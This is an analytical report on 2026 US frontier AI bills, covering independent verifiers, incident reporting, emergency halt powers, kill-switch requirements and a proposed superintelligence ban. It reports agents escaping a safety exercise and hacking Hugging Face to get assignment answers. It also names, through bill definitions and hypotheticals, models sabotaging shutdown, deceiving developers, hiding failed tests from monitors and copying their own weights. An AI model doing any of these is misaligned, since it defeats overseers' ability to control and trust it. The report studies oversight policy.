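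Measuring these abilities will probably get harder as models improve. METR often rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length were 25 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach 200 hours, or five working weeks, after a year. To compare a model with people, testers would then have to pay specialists to spend weeks on each task, and a newer model might be out before they finished. Even a well-funded federal agency would have this problem.

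### How much the outsiders can see

Both leading American developers expanded access for outside assessors this fall. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees, and compared the six evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups.

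These four organizations have different jobs. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit. Apollo Research will check whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

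The table compares the terms with the most public detail. Apollo's publication terms are as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests and many transcripts |
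| What the company can remove | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| Can the assessor say that something is missing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

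Anthropic's terms are broader. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. OpenAI did agree to send Transluce's complete findings, which the public can't read, to a safety committee of its foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

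The public also may not see the evidence, even when evaluators get generous access. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment of automated research, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know what METR thinks and roughly why, but they have to take a good deal on trust. Federal testers would face the same conflict between letting others check a result and protecting trade secrets, and classified tests would make it worse.

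Access during development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this year's breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Testers who received a copy of the model a month before release would learn almost nothing about those risks.

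### What tests can settle

Tests are good at proving that something is possible. If one volunteer using Larkspur's model reaches the pump controls, officials know that a novice can do it, however small the sample. Tests can also show whether a particular jailbreak works, whether a safeguard is running on every version of a product, and whether a monitor catches misbehavior that testers have planted.

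Showing that a model is safe is much harder, especially where the worry is loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify. Cotra would like outside investigators to spend less effort checking those claims and more producing and publishing their own evidence. This seems right for a field this young, but it is awkward for a law that requires a pass or fail decision by a set date.

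Even with perfect measurements, officials would have to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Larkspur's model, for example, might add one attack on a water plant every three years but also help utilities fix thousands of flaws. Aviation regulators made a similar decision when they judged how much danger passengers should accept. They want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers then work out whether a design meets that standard.

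Congress has not decided what probability of catastrophic harm from AI is too high. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan defines how large the harm must be to count as catastrophic but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable", according to Broadband Breakfast. A regulator, an auditor or the company itself would have to set the acceptable probability.

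## June and July 2026: the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed treating a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable only if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Private verifiers licensed by the government would make that judgment. The proposal first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Seven weeks later, the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill built around the same proposal.

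### The June draft

The sponsors released the draft on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) lists four co-sponsors, two from each party. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the draft as a real compromise. Obernolte had backed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but accepted binding duties for developers, while Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, agreed to a broad bar on state laws.

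Much of the draft had little to do with frontier models, including its provisions on AI lessons in schools, research computing and the renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would also have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every six months, an independent verification organization (IVO) would have checked whether the company was following its framework and whether its precautions were good enough. CAISI would have licensed the IVOs and received $100 million a year for three years, with permission to pay technical experts more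 than the usual federal salaries. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million.

Nearly all of this would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The time limit applied to CAISI's authority, the disclosure rules, the IVO reviews and the bar on state laws about AI development.

The bar on state laws drew most of the criticism. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it a "generational mistake". His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Industry groups were more favorable to the draft. TechNet, which represents technology executives,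 called it "a constructive starting point", and the trade group NetChoice supported the effort but told Roll Call that the audits were too aggressive and could expose trade secrets.

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good as written. He liked its rulemaking powers, which would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the frameworks that companies publish. He wrote that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that California can do little about it.

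Bullock objected that the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" AI development, and that courts would probably judge a law by its effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not allow. Bullock argued that, by similar reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He was even more worried that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

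### What changed in seven weeks

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The bill keeps the draft's rules on frontier AI but omits its provisions on schools and layoffs, along with most of the others. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and neither had acted by September, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record.

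The bill cut the draft's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as in New York and Illinois. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, rather than when it discovers one, as in the draft, so a company can't wait until its investigation is over to report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

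The bill counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

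Only the second requires injury or damage. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and that such incidents should not stay secret. The bill would probably require a company to report such an escape, although it does not define loss of control.

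Reportable incidents in the June draft also included any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures", which could have covered every successful jailbreak. The sponsors dropped this provision, which may spare the government thousands of trivial reports but will also cause officials to miss some early warnings.

The definition of catastrophic risk changed too. The figures stayed at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come about in one of these ways:

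- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In July, the sponsors added cyber weapons and the words "single incident". Because of those words, a hundred separate attacks that each injured 40 people would not meet the casualty test, even though they would injure 4,000 people in all.

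The sponsors removed protection for whistleblowers. Under the bill, anyone may confidentially report an incident to the Commerce Department, but nothing in it stops a company from firing an employee who does so. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this omission. The loss is limited because the draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law, and Bullock points out that California already protects them. Neither version would protect an employee who reported something dangerous but legal.

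### Three tiers of developer

The draft had two tiers, both based on revenue. The House text of the July bill has three, and the upper two also depend on how much a company spends on AI. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
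| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; register and name its main owners; regularly send the government a summary of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Retain an IVO; give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems; respond to its recommendations; publish a redacted version of its reports |

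A company has to pass both financial tests to move to a higher tier. Suppose a research laboratory called Tern has raised $20 billion from investors, spent $12 billion over three years, and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, but has no revenue. The June draft would have put no duties on Tern, because even its lowest tier required $50 million in revenue. Under the July bill, Tern would be a frontier developer and would have to report incidents, but it would stay in the lowest tier because it has no revenue.

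Tern might also never have to publish anything if it used its model only for its own research, because the bill requires a report only when a company makes a model available to outsiders. If Tern then earned $60 million, it would become a large developer and would normally have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It still would not need an IVO until its revenue over 36 months passed $5 billion.

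King considers the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, but he wants Congress to close this loophole by counting a company as very large if it meets either test. This seems right, because a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier, and the danger from its model doesn't depend on whether the company has customers.

Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defends the tiers as a way to regulate a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. The tiers would still do both if they counted spending as well as revenue.

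### One verification cycle

An IVO decides how often to report on a company, but must report at least every six months. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company whose model might help a novice attack a water plant, is now a very large developer. Its verifier finds that the classifiers screening users' requests do not cover one of its products.

On day 0 the verifier sends its report to Larkspur and the Commerce Department at the same time. The report describes the gap, recommends a correction and notes any records that Larkspur would not let the verifier see. By day 14 Larkspur must tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has 7 days, until day 21 at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 Larkspur must send the department a report that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report and a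 summary of its findings.

Oddly, the June draft would have had the verifier give its opinion on the company's response before the company had to describe that response in writing.

If new information between reports shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the verifier has 7 days to send a supplemental report, and the company has 21 days to complete a similar exchange. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

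### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The verifier judges whether Larkspur has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means precautions good enough to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The simplest way to apply the test is to compare expected values, which are probabilities multiplied by amounts.

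With better safeguards, Larkspur's model would add about 0.35 attacks on water plants a year. Suppose 2% of those attacks would be catastrophic and that each catastrophe would kill 1,000 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The Transportation Department values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so a catastrophe would cost about $20 billion in all. The expected harm is then

0.35 × 0.02 × $20 billion = $140 million a year

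With the weaker safeguards, which allowed 3.5 attacks a year, the expected harm would be $1.4 billion.

The benefits are harder to estimate. Suppose customers pay Larkspur $4 billion a year for the model. Most of them could do nearly as well with Larkspur's previous model, and the new one is worth only $500 million more to them. A verifier might consider even this too generous and count only the $100 million of damage the model prevents by finding flaws in utilities' software.

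| How the verifier values the benefits | Better safeguards: $140 million expected harm | Weaker safeguards: $1.4 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All sales: $4 billion | Passes | Passes |
| Gain over the previous model: $500 million | Passes | Fails |
| Damage prevented at utilities: $100 million | Fails | Fails |

A verifier that counted all sales would accept up to a 20% chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, since 20% of $20 billion is $4 billion. One that counted only the repairs at utilities would accept up to a 0.5% chance. The bill does not specify which benefits count, who must receive them or what to compare the model with.

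The gain over the previous model is probably the best measure, because that is what the public would lose if Larkspur kept the new model off the market. A verifier should measure risk the same way, counting only attacks that criminals could not have carried out with other models.

The test is even less informative about loss of control, because nobody has good estimates of the probability, and two careful experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. If losing control of a model would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance each year amounts to $10 million in expected annual harm, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to $10 billion.

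The Commerce Department could settle some of this, because the bill requires it to set minimum requirements for assessments. It could specify how to value benefits, or require a safety margin, such as benefits at least ten times the expected harm. Without such rules, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one more likely to reach a favorable conclusion.

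The test also applies only to very large developers, because the simpler audit in the middle tier covers only compliance.

### Must the developer make the corrections?

Suppose Larkspur replies on day 14 that extending the classifiers would cost too much and that it will leave the product unchanged. The verifier calls this response inadequate on day 21, and Larkspur files the opinion with the Commerce Department on day 30. Larkspur has met every deadline. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a filing or misleading the government about the company's response, but none for rejecting a recommendation.

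Bullock raised this problem with the June draft, and the July bill only partly solves it. The bill directs the department to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But this instruction is in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, so it could refer to a verifier's own failings. The bill also sets no penalty for a developer that breaks such a rule.

The department might do better to use its power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It could require every framework to include a promise to fix the problems a verifier finds. A developer that broke the promise would be violating its own framework, and the bill allows fines for that. Bullock warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that stretch a broad grant of power, so it would be safer for Congress to add a sentence requiring companies to fix the problems.

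Some supporters think the information is valuable enough on its own. In the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of micromanaging developers. A record of ignored warnings could hurt Larkspur in court, since the bill does not protect developers from lawsuits. But the public might not see the whole record. Larkspur must publish the verifier's report with redactions, but it does not have to publish its own refusal or the opinion that followed.

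ARI objects more broadly that even the very large developers still make the initial decision to release a risky model. An unfavorable assessment does not block a release, and the government can step in only with an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Who pays the verifier, and who can sue it

Larkspur chooses and pays its verifier. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for their ratings, and many top-rated securities failed. For this reason, Bullock expects the Illinois audits to become a "race to the bottom" in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal licenses and conflict-of-interest rules could prevent this.

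Under the bill, the department can license only applicants that have shown they are independent of the AI industry, and it must revoke the license of an IVO that loses its independence or seriously departs from its approved methods. It can also order another assessment to check a finding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent. The bill bans making payment depend on the result of the simpler compliance audit, but it has no such ban for IVOs, so the department would have to add one.

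A verifier also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. The sponsors added this exception in July. It gives verifiers a strong reason to document problems and recommend fixes, because doing so protects their licenses if the developer does not act.

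King adds that competition will reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer may well prefer a fast and cheap verifier to a strict one, and a thorough verifier may look slow. If only five companies were large enough to need an IVO, a verifier that lost one of them would lose a fifth of its potential clients. The threat to revoke licenses is a better safeguard, but the department has to be willing and able to carry it out.

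It may not be able to. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appears only in one line of the bill's definitions. The Secretary would appoint this person without Senate confirmation. The bill drops the draft's $100 million a year and its special hiring powers, and it never mentions CAISI. Yet the new office would have 180 days to write its main rules. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so it can supply the department and the verifiers with good tests.

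The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so victims could not sue an IVO for carelessness or for property losses alone. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and an IVO that followed its obligations and the department's rules would not be liable.

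Some protection is justified because a small firm could not pay for a $20 billion disaster and insurers might refuse to cover it, so few verifiers might enter the market without immunity. But immunity fits badly with what some supporters say about the bill. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the idea of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, they would mostly be accountable to the department that licenses them. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at several times its annual fees, which would make carelessness expensive without bankrupting every firm that makes a mistake.

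### Thresholds that can only rise

The department would have to review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years. It is supposed to set them so that the law covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, but it could only raise them.

King, though a supporter, wants the department to be able to move the compute threshold in either direction, and would prefer that a model also qualify if it scores high enough on certain tests of dangerous abilities. The best argument for the one-way rule is that it assures small companies that officials can't bring them under the law simply by lowering a threshold. Congress could offer much the same protection by letting officials lower the compute threshold but not the revenue and spending thresholds.

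### State laws and the missing three-year limit

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and control their own purchases of it. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

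The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. King, however, describes the clause as displacing "new" state rules, which suggests that existing laws might survive. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which makes more sense if it covers existing laws. If the sponsors don't clarify this, a court might have to decide.

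The clause may also apply more broadly than the sponsors intend. ARI worries that it could displace laws that protect patients and consumers, and the text partly supports this concern. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic risks. If a state required the makers of diagnostic AI to report dangerous errors to its health department, the clause could displace that law, even though the federal reporting rules would not cover a small medical model.

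However, the clause does not clearly prevent a state from setting its own safety standards. A state could apparently forbid the release of a model that helps people make nerve agents, but it could not require an outside audit to check whether a company had complied.

A bigger problem is that the clause would take effect at once, while the department would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks. The IVO requirement would start even later, a year after the department licenses the first verifier with room for a client, and would never start if the department licensed no one. If the first licensing took nine months, the very large developers would not need a verifier until 21 months after enactment, and the first report might not arrive until month 27.

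The nonprofit AVERI, which supports the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, proposing that the government do the assessments itself until a healthy market for private verifiers exists. AVERI's change would be easy to make and would add little burden for developers, since they already have to comply with the California law.

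The June draft limited preemption to three years, but section 9 of the July bill sets no limit, and Trahan's summary of the bill mentions none. ARI is therefore right that the restriction on the states would be permanent unless Congress changed it. The bill's new federal duties would also be permanent, whereas the draft's main duties would have expired along with the preemption. Press accounts of a three-year limit, including those from Axios and Roll Call, describe the June draft.

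## Powers to halt a model, and proposals to ban superintelligence

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the only part of the bill that would let the government stop a company from training, selling or using a model. On 23 July 2026, the day the bill was introduced, Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Both powers are for emergencies. In September, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed outlawing the most advanced AI altogether.

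### What the Commerce Secretary could order

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a verifier.

The U.S. House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the disaster to be years away. A court would probably give "imminent" some weight, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

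The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts particular users or purposes, or that allows the model only with certain safeguards. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, plus a technical assessment if the department has published methods for one. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

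Orders also apply to versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name.

The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term may be the better deterrent. Larkspur, a hypothetical company, sells $4 billion a year of access to its model, or about $11 million a day. If the government counted one violation a day, Larkspur's daily sales would exceed the fine.

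### From a referral to a court ruling

Suppose that on 1 March, Larkspur's verifier concludes that a new jailbreak spreading online gets past the company's safeguards and lets novices take over water plants. The verifier has 72 hours, until 4 March, to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral and could also have acted without one.

On 5 March the Secretary serves a provisional order without notice, and it takes effect at once. The order stops public access but lets approved water utilities keep using the model to find flaws in their own systems. Congress must receive a copy within three days, but the public might not hear of the order because the bill requires publication only of final orders.

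Larkspur has until 15 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 14 April at the latest. The department must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. However, the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the hearing is closer to an internal appeal than to a trial.

The provisional order expires on 19 April, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. A decision on 14 April would leave five days. If the department missed that deadline, it could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

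The Secretary issues the final order on 16 April, and Larkspur can now sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge decides whether the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not how dangerous the model is. That mostly means checking that the department considered the important evidence and explained its decision. Larkspur would probably win if it had fixed its safeguards in March and the department had ignored tests showing that the fix worked, and would probably lose if government testers had got past the new safeguards in April.

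Either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment. The final order would expire on 15 July, perhaps before the appeal was over, unless the Secretary renewed it. Larkspur might get its model back on the market sooner by asking the Secretary to lift the order, since the Secretary must answer such a request within 14 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Section 8 assumes that a company can shut its model down when told to. The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Lieu–Moran bill, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving operations that depend on it to an earlier version. A sudden shutdown could be dangerous if hospitals or power grids relied on the model.

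The bill covers AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26 operations, which is the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computation before the bill applies. The department would update the definition every year, so it could correct for this.

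| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the under secretary for AI security | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Companies covered | All frontier developers | Companies that offer covered AI as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
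| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Lieu–Moran bill defines an incident as a model sabotaging an attempt to shut it down, hiding something from a monitor, pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. In Larkspur's case, Homeland Security would have to wait for the first attack on a water plant before acting, while the Commerce Secretary could act on the verifier's warning.

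But most of these incidents would count even if they caused no harm. A coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitor might qualify. The department's response would have to be proportionate, so it could not lawfully shut down a whole service over a hidden test, but it would have grounds to issue some kind of order against almost any large developer.

The bill also exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the kind of case its sponsors worry about most. Lieu says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill is urgent because closed-weight models, whose weights developers keep private, are already hacking other companies. The best-known victim is Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment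 during a safety exercise and hacked the site to find answers to their assignment.

OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The sponsors could settle the matter by writing the bill so that the exemption ends as soon as a model affects anyone outside the test.

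### When the weights are out of reach

Both powers depend on a company controlling the model, but a model can be copied quickly. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model fill 1 terabyte, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two and a quarter hours. A thief, or a model escaping with its own weights, could finish copying the weights long before a verifier's 72 hours ran out.

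If Larkspur had published its weights, an order under section 8 could stop it from hosting or improving the model. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped Larkspur get around it, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier. The rule on modified versions wouldn't bind the stranger either, because it extends an order to more models but not to more people. The Lieu–Moran bill would not cover a company that published weights without also offering the model as a service.

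The government could still make a large model harder to use through the companies that rent out chips, but neither bill lets it give orders to a cloud company unconnected to the developer. Section 8 could affect a Chinese developer's American business but not its computers in China. An emergency order is therefore most useful while one American company has the only copy of a model, which is a good reason for section 8 to cover development and internal use.

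### What a president can already do

Presidents already have some power to stop a dangerous model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Commerce Department export controls had temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models about a month before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Trump's view that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president assumes that presidents already have enough of this power.

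Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners in the United States. A company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones might have to temporarily suspend access for everyone. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill defense orders first and allocate scarce materials, but it has no clear provision for stopping a product because it is dangerous.

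None of these statutes clearly covers an American company that uses a dangerous model on its own computers for its own research. Trump's claim is more plausible for models with foreign customers. Rep. Ted Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from his office, that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

Section 8 would also take some power from the president. The Office of Lori Trahan says it would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, though officials could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

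The Lieu–Moran bill could conflict with the same rule, because section 8 overrides any law that does not expressly refer to it. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security would have to argue that it issued its orders in response to a past incident, not an imminent risk.

### Political misuse and due process

The Commerce Secretary works for the president, who might want to punish a company for criticizing him or to help its rival. Section 8 makes such abuse harder by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress, and limiting how long an order lasts. But no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary let the order against Larkspur expire on 19 April without issuing a final one, no court could ever review it, and Larkspur might have lost about $490 million in sales.

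Section 8 makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. The exception might not cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation for a chief executive's speech.

The government usually must offer a hearing before it takes away property, but the Supreme Court allows a later hearing in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately to protect the public. Under that law, a mine owner could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. The Lieu–Moran bill is similar in this respect, although its orders never expire. Section 8 has more elaborate procedures, but its longer wait for a judge makes it more vulnerable to a due-process challenge. Congress could fix this by letting courts review provisional orders within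 a few days.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and released the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

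*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

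The first definition, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, does not require AI to exceed human ability. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the later text as covering systems that exceed human ability. If the final law kept the word "matches", the ban would apply much sooner.

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that a system needs only one of these traits to be banned, and that the ban covers developing, using,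 possessing or funding such a system.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. An engineer who trained a model knowing that it might have a banned trait could therefore be at risk of prosecution, even if nobody could have confirmed the trait before training.

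The pause would last until the new department finished its rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of its creation in 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire many of its experts. A president who opposed the law could shorten the pause by issuing weak rules, and one who left the department unstaffed could make the pause last for years.

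Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

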